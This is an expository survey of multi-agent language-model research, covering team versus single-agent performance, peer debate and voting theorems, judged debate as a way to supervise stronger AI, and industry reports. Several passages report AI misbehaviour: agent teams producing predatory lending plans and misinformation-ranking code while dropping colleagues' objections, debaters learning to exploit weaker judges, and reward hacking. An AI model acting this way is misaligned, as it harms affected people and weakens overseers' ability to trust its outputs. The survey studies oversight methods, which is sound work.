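Agents may also give good information too little weight after it has been shared. According to Infobae, summarising a CNBC report, researchers at Emory and Stanford found that teams of agents performed worse than their most capable member, even when they knew which member that was. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse.

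### Teams that beat one agent with all the evidence

Although agents can lose a lot when they share evidence, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* that one agent with all the evidence does not always do better. They built 180 planning tasks in which each agent sees part of the situation and the team must agree on one plan. In the menu tasks, two agents choose dishes for two guests, and each agent has incomplete information about the available ingredients and the guests' tastes. In the allocation tasks, a leader and two workers divide up jobs without exceeding their own limits or a shared budget, of which each sees only a part.

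The researchers scored each plan as a percentage of the best possible one and gave zero to any plan that broke a limit. They compared teams that could talk for up to six rounds with a single agent that had all the observations and answered once. They made 42 comparisons across seven models, each tested with and without mathematical tools. The single agent won 35 of them, including every menu comparison. On menus with numerical ratings and no tools, GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.6 as a single agent and 12.1 as a team.

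The team's seven wins all came in the allocation tasks. Some were too small to mean much, such as GLM-4.7's lead of 1.6 points, but others were substantial. With tools, GPT-4.1-mini scored 68.0 as a team and 44.8 as a single agent, and Qwen3-30B scored 60.0 as a team and 36.2 as a single agent.

Wang and colleagues then gave every agent all the observations and let teams discuss the allocation tasks. This separates the effect of discussion from the effect of dividing the evidence. The table gives the scores without tools.

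| Model | One agent, all evidence | Team, divided evidence | Team, all evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7 | 80.3 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 53.5 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 58.5 | 60.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40.5 | 49.7 | 55.0 |

When every agent had all the evidence, discussion raised scores by 4 to 21 points. Dividing the evidence among the agents then lowered scores by 5 to 34 points. GPT-5.1 gained little from discussion and lost 15 points when the evidence was divided, so the single agent did better than the team. With GPT-4.1-mini, the team did better even though none of its members had seen all the evidence, because discussion added more than 14 points and dividing the evidence took away about 5.

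These results are consistent with the theorem. In the allocation tasks, the combined observations determine the best plan, so an ideal decision maker who saw them all would score 100. The single agents in the table all scored below 100, so it was possible for a team to do better.

In one failed plan for running a cafeteria, the single agent worked out that three jobs would take one worker 7 hours when only 6 were available, but assigned all three to that worker anyway. In the team, the agents checked each proposal against their own limits and rejected the ones that broke them. With tools, GPT-4.1-mini's plans stayed within the limits 80% of the time when it ran as a team and 48% of the time when it ran as a single agent, which probably accounts for most of the difference in score.

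The study doesn't show that this checking requires several agents. The teams had several rounds while the single agent had one, and the researchers switched off the models' internal thinking. A single agent told to compare its final plan with the limits might well have noticed the extra hour.

GPT-5.1's team also left information from its tools unused. In the allocation tasks, a solver gave the team plans that would have scored 96.7 on average, but the team never adopted the solver's final plan exactly and scored 76.1. The agents tended to redo the calculation themselves and replace a good plan with a worse one.

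### Objections that reach no one

A team can also lose an objection that one of its members raised. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, studied this in AI teams with roles like those in a company. The researchers work at Anthropic, the Constellation Institute and MATS, a research training programme. In ten of the twelve tasks, a team of consultants answered a request from a client, such as a bank that wanted to make more money from loans. In the other two, a team of programmers built a system to recommend news or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

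The researchers wrote the requests so that business success conflicted with ethics, and based the consulting tasks on real US enforcement cases. Other language models graded the consultants' proposals for business value and ethics, using criteria from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. For the software, the researchers measured results such as page views and missed cases of sepsis.

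On scales from 0 to 1, the consulting teams using Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business and 0.48 lower on ethics. The differences on the software tasks were smaller but in the same directions. In one example, a single agent refused to help the bank target poor and minority customers for repeated refinancing and proposed fairer products instead. The team produced a detailed plan to find such customers by postcode and paperwork to defend the practice.

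The business and ethics scores partly measure the same thing, because the business criteria penalise a proposal that replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one. A refusal therefore scores badly on business and well on ethics, but refusals account for only about 22% of the ethics gap. Crowdworkers also judged the teams' proposals less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 in a sample of 74, though only one person rated each proposal.

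Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. Agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did not consider them. Some agents ignored emails that raised objections and then stopped writing to the senders. The final proposal therefore came from the agents that had no objection, or mentioned the concern only as a risk to manage. A single agent kept the request and its own doubts in one context, so it could not drop an objection by ignoring another agent.

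In one run of the news task, one agent wrote documentation promising to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% of the single agent's. This looks at least as much like a misunderstanding between the two agents as a decision to trade honesty for page views.

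These results differ from the others in this section because the team did better on the business score and worse on the ethics score, rather than simply doing worse at the same goal. The theorem compares systems under one loss, so it doesn't determine how a company should weigh the two scores. The transcripts suggest that dividing the labour can change the goal the team pursues in practice, if the agents with narrow jobs never have to consider the rest of that goal.

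The effect also depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same in the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send their emails properly.

The dropped objections are a plausible explanation, but the researchers didn't test it by restoring the objections and measuring whether the proposals improved. The office tasks of Sun and colleagues suggest that restoring them might help, since executors there stopped taking forbidden actions once the handoff included a plain instruction to stop and the reason for it. A consulting team might similarly need a rule that the final writer receives every objection in its original words and has to answer it.

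## Debate and voting: theorems and tests

Researchers use the word "debate" for two procedures. In *peer debate*, models of similar ability discuss a question and then usually vote, with the aim of getting a better answer from the group. In *judged debate*, two debaters argue for opposite answers, and a judge with less knowledge or weaker reasoning than theirs picks one. Judged debate began as a proposal for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people who check their work.

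### Discussion that changes nothing on average

In the equal-cost experiments, peer debate often did no better than a vote on the debaters' first answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. In its model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for each time that answer appears among the answers it can see, including its own.

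Let $S$ be an agent's total weight, $p$ the share on the right answer, $n$ the number of answers it sees, and $c$ the number of those that are right. Its new share is

$$p' = \frac{Sp + c}{S + n}.$$

If the agents it sees have an average share of $p$ too, the expected value of $c$ is $np$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p.$$

A *martingale* is a process whose expected next value equals its current value. Discussion can move an agent towards the right answer or away from it, but these effects cancel out on average.

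Suppose five identical agents each have a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the only wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If four of the first five answers are right, the weights become 7 and 3, and each agent is right 70% of the time. If only two are right, the weights become 5 and 5, and each agent is right 50% of the time. Averaged over all possible sets of first answers, each agent's chance of being right stays at 60%.

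The theorem is about each agent's belief, and discussion can still change the accuracy of the vote. Before any discussion, a vote of these five agents is right 68.3% of the time. After one round it is right 66.7% of the time, because all five have moved in the same direction and their errors are now correlated. If each agent had started right only 40% of the time, the same round would have raised the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3%. In this example, discussion makes the group behave a little more like one agent, which lowers accuracy when the majority is usually right and raises it when the majority is usually wrong.

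The condition on the average share holds automatically when identical agents all see one another's answers. Choi and colleagues also extend the result to agents that differ, for which a measure of the whole group's belief is a martingale. A more important assumption is that agents only count answers. An agent in the model gives an answer the same weight whether it comes from a careful proof or a lucky guess, although the point of a debate is presumably for agents to read one another's arguments.

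The agents in the model have no separate evidence either, so another agent's answer indicates only what that agent is inclined to say. Ideal reasoners with independent evidence would do better. In the sensor example, an agent with one reading that is correct 80% of the time assigns the truth an average probability of 0.68. Learning a second agent's reading raises the average to 0.76.

Choi and colleagues also prove that a vote becomes almost certain to be right as agents are added, provided that the right answer is more likely than any other single answer, even if its probability is well below 50%. With four options, a right answer at 40% and a runner-up at 20%, the main theorem applies only above 100 agents, although an appendix covers smaller groups. The condition fails on any question where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

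### Where the vote won

Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate on seven benchmarks, using five copies of a small model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama 3.1 8B. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averaged their results and found voting about three points ahead. With Qwen, voting averaged 76.9% and the best form of debate 73.8%, but the gap came from one set of arithmetic problems, where voting scored 99% and that form of debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both scored about 73%. With Llama, voting led by about two points on those six.

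The arithmetic result doesn't fit the model well. A single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, more often than the debating agents. They probably talked one another out of right answers, which would be a downward drift rather than a neutral one.

To preserve right answers, the researchers then let any agent that had found one keep it, and accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. This requires already knowing the answer, so they also tested a rule that could be used in practice: agents kept their answer if it matched the previous round's majority. That rule raised Qwen's average in a two-round debate from 73.3% to about 76%, still just below the plain vote.

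The best way to reach a decision also seems to depend on the task. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that requiring agents to reach a consensus improved results on knowledge questions by 2.8%, while voting improved results on reasoning questions by 13.2%.

### Agents that check what they read

Several replies from 2026 keep the mathematics but no longer give every answer equal weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that if agents give more weight to confident answers, and confident answers are more likely to be right, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. More varied first answers also help, but only by improving the starting point. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique to each agent's update and trains models so that the critique favours right answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*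 (2026) discusses the martingale theorem alongside a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, in which debate improves expected accuracy whenever one of the responses strongly fits the truth.

In the example with weights of 3 and 2, suppose a right answer adds two to the weight and a wrong one adds one. A single round then raises the average belief in the right answer from 0.60 to about 0.68. These theorems are consistent with Choi and colleagues, who also say that debate needs some bias towards the truth. The theorems show that such a bias is enough, but not whether real agents have it.

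*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits questions into those where the first vote is right, those where some agent has the right answer but is outvoted, and those where no agent has it. Suppose that out of 100 questions, these groups contain 72, 12 and 16. If debate recovers the right answer on 6 of the 12, finds it on 1 of the 16 and spoils 3 of the 72, the net gain over the vote is 4. Debate therefore helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. If the agents agree on every answer at the start, no right answer has been outvoted, so debate can gain only by finding answers that no agent had.

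The numbers were similar in one of the paper's tests, which used four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B that the researchers had chosen for their complementary strengths. On 300 exam questions, the first vote was right 72.3% of the time, and at least one agent was right 84.0% of the time. Five rounds of debate raised accuracy to 76.3%, closing about a third of that gap. By then, the share of questions on which at least one agent was right had also fallen to 76.3%, so when the group was wrong, no agent still had the right answer.

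Ordinary debate also beat a vote over 20 answers, which the paper treats as an equal budget, by 3.2 points with Qwen3-4B and 1.9 points with OLMo-3-7B. More than three quarters of debate's lead with Qwen3-4B came from 60 questions on morality, so that lead may not be reliable.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence about the mechanism. The researchers took cases in which the first answers included a right one and a wrong one. They removed the stated answers from the other agents' reasoning, then showed an agent either correct reasoning or equally long incorrect reasoning. In all four combinations of model and benchmark, agents favoured the right answer more after reading correct reasoning than after reading incorrect reasoning. They were therefore responding to the content of the arguments, which the counting model rules out.

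This ability seems to vary between models. Under the same debate procedure, the older Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing over a vote, while Qwen3-4B gained consistently. On a set of mathematics problems, OLMo agents scored lower after debating than in their first vote, even though some agents had right answers that the vote had missed.

### Multiplying probabilities instead of counting votes

Even a debate that conveys arguments well is limited by the information its agents have. Zhang and colleagues prove that votes and debates are garblings of the agents' pooled private information, including what each agent learned in training. As in the proof of Proposition 6, this follows because both procedures compute their results from that information alone.

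The bound applies equally to voting and debate, so it can't determine which to use. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one should try to estimate the pooled posterior directly. They multiply the agents' probabilities for each answer and rescale the results to add up to 1. This is the earlier pooling formula with all answers equally likely beforehand, so it depends on the same independence condition.

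Suppose three models choose between A and B. Two of them give A a probability of 0.55, and the third gives it 0.10. A majority vote picks A, but multiplying the models' probabilities for each option and normalizing gives B a probability of 0.86, because the third model is much more confident than the other two.

Language models don't output such probabilities reliably, so the researchers sampled five written answers from each model. A second model scored how well each answer matched each option, and a small trained network turned the scores into probabilities. Without this calibration, multiplying the scores gave only marginal gains.

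They tested five different models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 67.7% |
| Majority vote of the five models | 71.7% |
| Vote over five answers from each model | 74.0% |
| Two rounds of debate, everyone sees all answers | 74.2% |
| Product of probabilities | 76.3% |

The product came first on every benchmark. It beat the strongest competitor on each by 0.3 to 1.7 points, which is about as much as scores vary between runs.

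Debate among five different models beat the majority vote here, although debate among copies of one model had not. Differences in what the models know could explain the gain, but a vote over more answers from the same five models did just as well as the debate, so the gain may again come mainly from sampling.

Multiplying the models' probabilities gives too high a result when the models learned the same things. If five models with identical training each give an answer a probability of 0.8, the correct pooled probability is 0.8, but the normalized product is above 0.999. The top answer is the same, so accuracy doesn't suffer, but it would affect a decision that depends on a threshold, such as the repair that is worthwhile only above 0.909.

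Partial overlap can change the answer as well. Suppose two models rely on one shared source and each give A a probability of 0.7, while a third, with an independent source, gives A 0.2. Counting the shared source once puts A at 0.37, so the answer is B. The product counts it twice, which puts A at 0.58 and makes A the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the overconfidence and report that in their tests the method's advantage shrank gradually as the models became more alike.

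### Teams and their best member

The five-model vote did better than its best member on average, but other teams do not. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) is the study from Emory, Stanford and Apple that Infobae summarised. Teams of four agents with no assigned roles discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted.

In some tasks, the researchers controlled which agent had the expertise. Teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and one agent received the reasoning of NASA's experts. Since the other agents had no special information, an ideal team would have matched that agent. The teams' errors were 79% larger than the expert's, and 82% larger when the researchers told them who the expert was, so failure to identify the expert does not explain the gap. The teams used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, small models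 from 2024.

The results on standard benchmarks, with teams of different and mostly stronger models, are less bleak than the paper's summary suggests.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
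| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams that did not know which member was the expert fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of the scores in the last column, which assume that someone always knows whom to believe. The same teams were at most two points behind the best single model on four benchmarks, a negligible difference with 100 problems per benchmark. The gap was large only on MATH-500.

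Teams that knew which model was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but this comparison favours the teams. The researchers named the expert separately for each problem, based on which model did best on it, so the name gave the team outside information about the answer. A team that copied the named agent would have matched the scores in the last column. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the teams used less than half of that advantage.

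The transcripts suggest that the tendency to compromise was to blame, since teams did better when the other agents deferred to the expert. Compromise also seemed to protect teams from a member the researchers had told to sabotage the ranking. An agent that can't check an argument must either trust its source or average the source's view with the others, and averaging is safer when the source might be hostile.

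### A judge who can read one record

Judged debate relies on competition, so the judge doesn't need to know whom to trust. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018.

Suppose the supplier's folder contains 1,024 delivery records, and a judge who has time to read only one must decide whether exactly 312 deliveries were late. One debater claims that 312 were late and must give a count for each half of the records, say 150 and 162. The judge checks that these add up to 312. The other debater disputes the total and picks the half whose count it thinks is wrong, and the first debater splits that half in the same way. After ten splits, one record is left, and the judge reads it.

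If the total is wrong, the count for at least one of the two halves is also wrong, so an opponent who has counted the records can always trace the error to a single record. If the total is right and the first debater gives honest counts, every challenge ends at a record that confirms them. The judge reaches the right verdict after doing ten additions and reading one record, even though that record alone would have given them almost no information about the total.

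The argument applies to much more than counting. Whether White can force a win from some chess position depends on an enormous tree of moves and replies. If two perfect players play it out, a judge who knows only the rules can learn the answer by watching one game. Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play, a judge limited to a polynomial amount of computation can decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if they take exponential time. On its own, such a judge can solve only problems in the class P, which computer scientists believe is much smaller.

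The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally and that the judge makes no errors in the final check. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites work from the same year showing that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Optimal play is a demanding assumption. Suppose the opponent knows from an annual report that 312 is wrong, but has not counted the records. At each split it can only guess which half contains the error. If the first debater hides the whole error in one record, the opponent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it, so the judge will almost always see a record that confirms the false claim.

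This is a simple version of the *obfuscated-argument problem*, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. In the harder version, a dishonest debater builds a long argument from plausible steps without knowing which step is wrong. The honest debater can see that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step either. The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument, because some true claims need long arguments.

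In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded with *doubly-efficient debate*. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation, and a dishonest one gains nothing from using exponentially more. The debaters argue about a procedure whose steps are all laid out. The honest debater runs the procedure, finds a step where the opponent's version differs, and asks the judge to check that step. In the delivery example, this means counting the records. The method therefore doesn't help when the honest debater has good grounds for an answer but no procedure it could run in a reasonable time.

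Their *prover-estimator debate* of 2025 is meant for such cases. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability without having to find the false one. The prover may then dispute one of these probabilities, and the debate continues on that point. Suppose an argument depends on 100 statements all being true, and the estimator knows only that statements of this kind are wrong 1% of the time, independently. It can give each a probability of 0.99, which implies only a 37% probability that all 100 are true. The judge then has a reason to doubt the conclusion even though nobody has found an error.

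The same example shows the main limitation. If all 100 statements were true, an estimator could still give each a probability of 0.99, and the prover would have trouble showing that 1.00 was more accurate. The guarantee therefore depends on a stability assumption that small changes in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. Honest debaters would need arguments that meet this assumption, and some true claims may have none.

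### Judges without the text

In early experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Usually, two models read a long story and argued over a multiple-choice question about it, while the judge saw only the question and the debate. The experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

Elasky and colleagues and Carro and colleagues summarise this history similarly. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the judge couldn't see the story. Akbir Khan and colleagues confirmed this in 2024 with stronger models debating and weaker ones judging, and found that judges were more accurate when debaters were optimised to be persuasive. Debate's advantage was smaller when the judge could read the story too. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the tests of weaker judges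 to mathematics, coding and logic. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Much of the early benefit of debate therefore came from evidence. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence gives the judge an outside signal, as a researcher agent does when it passes on a page of the folder. We can infer little from these results about whether debate helps a judge who has every page but reasons less well than the debaters.

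### Judges who see the whole problem

Elasky and colleagues tested that case with newer models. A stronger model wrote a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle. A second instance of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, there was no critic, and the first instance defended its solution.

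| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The gains are in points of macro-F1, which weights right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0. The last two results are indistinguishable from zero.

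In the three successful pairs, the judges mainly became better at rejecting wrong solutions. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections, for instance by working through a counterexample. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked less once a critic had spoken, summarising its opinion instead of testing it. There were only five pairs, and the two without a better critic were also the two where judges checked less, so the data can't show which factor matters more.

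Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent critique produced nearly all the benefit with less computation. The theorem of Irving and colleagues relies on many rounds that narrow the dispute, so these experiments don't really test it. They test something closer to the checking described earlier, where a second agent does work that the first could not do as well.

Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models, with 507 human participants across five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific topics such as mirror life, taking three short turns each. By design, about half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. After a debate, the share of people who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

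A score of 57.6% on a two-way choice is still poor. The paper's claim that the benefit carries over to related questions is also weak. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the reported p-value is 1.0, which is no evidence of a real change. The largest improvement came from a weighted vote among several people, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Model judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Several model judges deliberating together did not do significantly better. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern.

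The difference between people and models may come more from prior knowledge than from reasoning. No text was hidden from anyone, but most participants had presumably never heard of mirror life, so the debaters' facts were new to them. GPT-5.2 chose the right statement 85% of the time before the debate, so the debate could add less new information.

Some researchers now use judged debate to train models, not just to question them. Carro and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues found in 2026 that training with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues reported the same year that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers intended. In this work, debate mainly serves to change the debaters' incentives rather than to inform one decision.

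### The same bound for peers and judges

It may seem odd that discussion adds nothing on average in one theorem and lets a judge solve enormously difficult problems in another. The garbling theorem is consistent with both. Let $J$ be the evidence that the judge already has, $D$ the debaters' pooled evidence and $T$ the transcript of the debate. For an ideal judge,

$$V(J,D;\ell) \;\le\; V(J,T;\ell) \;\le\; V(J;\ell).$$

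The left inequality is the garbling bound, and the right one holds because an ideal judge could ignore the transcript.

If the judge has not read the story, $V(J,D;\ell)$ can be far below $V(J;\ell)$, and the transcript can close much of the gap. Two debaters who have read the same story have no more evidence than one consultant, but an opponent has a reason to quote the sentence that a consultant would leave out. If the judge has the program and the full problem, all three quantities are equal unless the debaters learned something in training that the judge did not. In that case, the gains that Elasky and colleagues measured must come mostly from a smaller shortfall. A judge that misreads the transcript can also do worse than it would without one.

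The judge with 1,024 delivery records could be in either position, depending on why the judge reads only one. If the judge has no access to the others, the debaters bring new evidence. If the judge has access to them but no time to read them, an ideal decision maker would gain nothing from the debate, but this judge still gains a great deal.

Agents in a peer debate usually have much less information to share, because they have the same evidence and often the same training. Debate can still help in the case Zhao and colleagues isolated, where one agent happens to have found the right answer and the others can recognise it once they see the reasoning. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that judges gained only when the critic was better than they were and they checked what it said.

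## Reports from systems in use

Companies that run multi-agent systems see real requests, current models and customer complaints, which most experiments leave out. But they rarely give the single agent and the team the same budget, seldom publish their data, and are more likely to write about systems that worked. Many also sell what they describe. Anthropic, for example, charges for its models by the token, so it earns more from designs that use more tokens. Its recent advice to use fewer agents is therefore more credible than its earlier praise of large teams.

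### Parallel searches

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the system behind Claude's Research feature, which answers open-ended questions from the web and the user's own files. A lead agent plans the investigation and saves the plan outside its context, because the software cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts three to five subagents at once. Each subagent runs its own searches in its own context and returns its findings. The lead agent then either orders more research or writes the report, and a final agent uses the documents to add citations to the report.

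A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Anthropic doesn't give the scores behind that figure. If it is a relative gain on a score out of 100, the single agent scored at most about 53. One request was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the request among its workers and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and never found it.

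The pages that the workers retrieved were new evidence from outside the system. The plan, the workers' instructions, their condensed findings and the final report only reprocessed information the system already had. The citation agent also added no new evidence, although it read documents that the lead agent may have known only from summaries. The 90.2% therefore reflects both how much evidence each system collected and how well it used that evidence.

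Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to the number of tokens they use. In its data, single agents use about four times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

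The text of a retrieved page counts as tokens once an agent reads it, so an agent that reads fifty pages uses more tokens than one that reads five and also has more evidence. The 80% therefore can't be read as the share of the team's advantage that comes from extra computation, because it doesn't separate the effect of computation from the effect of evidence. It also comes from a different test than the 90.2%. It is consistent with the equal-budget experiments, in which much of the apparent benefit of teams disappeared.

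Anthropic also said that multi-agent systems work poorly for tasks in which all agents need the same context or one agent's work depends heavily on another's. It included most coding tasks in this group.

### One agent that writes

The day before Anthropic published this account, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, advised builders to avoid multi-agent systems. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines a team of agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One agent misunderstands its part and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. Another builds a bird that neither looks nor moves like the original, and the last agent has to combine the two.

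Giving both workers the original request and the full history of the work so far would fix the misunderstanding, but they could still choose different visual styles because neither can see what the other is doing. Yan concludes that actions carry implicit decisions and that conflicting decisions produce bad results. He recommends a single agent working in one continuous context. If the task outgrows that context, a separate model can compress the history, though he admits this is hard to get right.

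This problem differs from most of the losses described so far. The bird's style adds no information about what the user wants, so both workers could have all the evidence and still produce parts that clash, because neither knows the other's choices. As in the connector problem, each part may look fine by itself.

Yan gave an invented example and no measurements. Yan's argument also conflicts less with Anthropic's account than the two titles suggest, because Anthropic's worker agents mostly read, while Yan's write. Two agents that search for different companies, for example, have few decisions to coordinate.

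Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that Cognition was using several agents after all, in what he calls a narrower class of designs. Several agents contribute to the reasoning, but only one changes the code. In one design, a second agent reviews the finished code. In another, a cheaper model can get input from a more capable one when it fails to make progress.

The second design worked poorly at first. Cognition's own model SWE-1.5 was not good at recognising when it needed help or knowing what to ask, so the more capable model often had no chance to contribute. Yan reports gains when both models were strong, with Claude and GPT models each taking the subtasks they do best, but he gives no figures. This is consistent with the view that a different base model can add something that a copy can't.

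Cognition also has manager agents that divide a large job among other Devins. This seems to stretch the single-writer rule, because several agents now write code, and the result depends on the manager finding parts that don't interfere with each other. Yan says making the system feel coherent took more work than expected. Managers assumed their workers knew things they had never been told, and workers didn't pass on discoveries that mattered to the rest of the team. He remains sceptical of large groups of agents that negotiate freely. The best-known demonstrations, such as a web browser and a C compiler built by many agents, had a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

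### Teams that build whole applications

Vals AI, a company that benchmarks other companies' models, ran the most careful comparison among these reports, *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026). GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications from written specifications. Each model worked both as a single agent and as a team, at medium and maximum reasoning effort. The lead agent in a team could run up to five workers at a time. Browser agents then tested the finished applications by clicking through them, and the score is the share of tests that passed. An application's database, interface and other parts have to fit together, so conflicting decisions of the kind Yan described should lower the score.

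In each cell below, the single agent comes first and the team second.

| Model and effort | Score | Average cost per application | Median runtime (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% / 84.9% | \$1.22 / \$3.07 | 12.4 / 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% / 90.4% | \$4.82 / \$8.54 | 38.4 / 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% / 91.2% | \$4.08 / \$9.10 | 20.3 / 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% / 93.2% | \$23.77 / \$122 | 74.7 / 174.1 |

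The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Only Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort was statistically significant (p = 0.005), and it would remain so after correcting for four comparisons. The other comparisons don't rule out a benefit. For Opus at maximum effort, for example, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3.

Sol's gain doesn't show that a team is the best use of the money, because the medium-effort team cost two and a half times as much as the agent it beat. Interpolating between Sol's two single-agent results suggests that one agent would score roughly 83.5% for the team's \$3.07 on a linear cost scale, or 85.3% on a logarithmic one. The team scored 84.9%, about what would be expected from a single agent at that price. Switching models was better value than using a Sol team or spending more on a single Sol agent. A single Opus agent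 at medium effort scored 91.5% for \$4.08, less than half the cost of Sol's best team.

Most of the extra cost came from rereading. Each worker keeps the specification and its own work in context, and the software sends all of it again with every call to the model. At maximum effort, Opus's workers read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent. A team can therefore cost five times as much without doing five times as much reasoning. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and similarly attributes the overhead to duplicated context, messages between agents and summaries for handoffs.

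The two models organised their teams differently. Sol's lead agent divided the work within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead agent usually wrote down how the parts would fit together first, then started successive groups of agents to build and test them, which is why its teams were slower than its single agents.

The scores show little sign of the damage that Yan predicted in 2025. The worst result for a team was a loss of 0.3 points, with a 95% interval extending to a loss of 3.2. With these models, a lead agent that integrates and tests the parts seems able to control conflicts, at least when the task is to build a new, moderate-sized application. Changing a large existing program may be harder.

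### Moving work back into one agent

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic began advising many of its customers to use fewer agents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) criticises company systems that copy the organisation chart by giving every department its own agent. In several deployments, a single agent with *skills* (sets of instructions it loads only when needed) often did better than a team of specialists. It also did better than one agent with every instruction in one enormous prompt, and its cost and delay were often lower.

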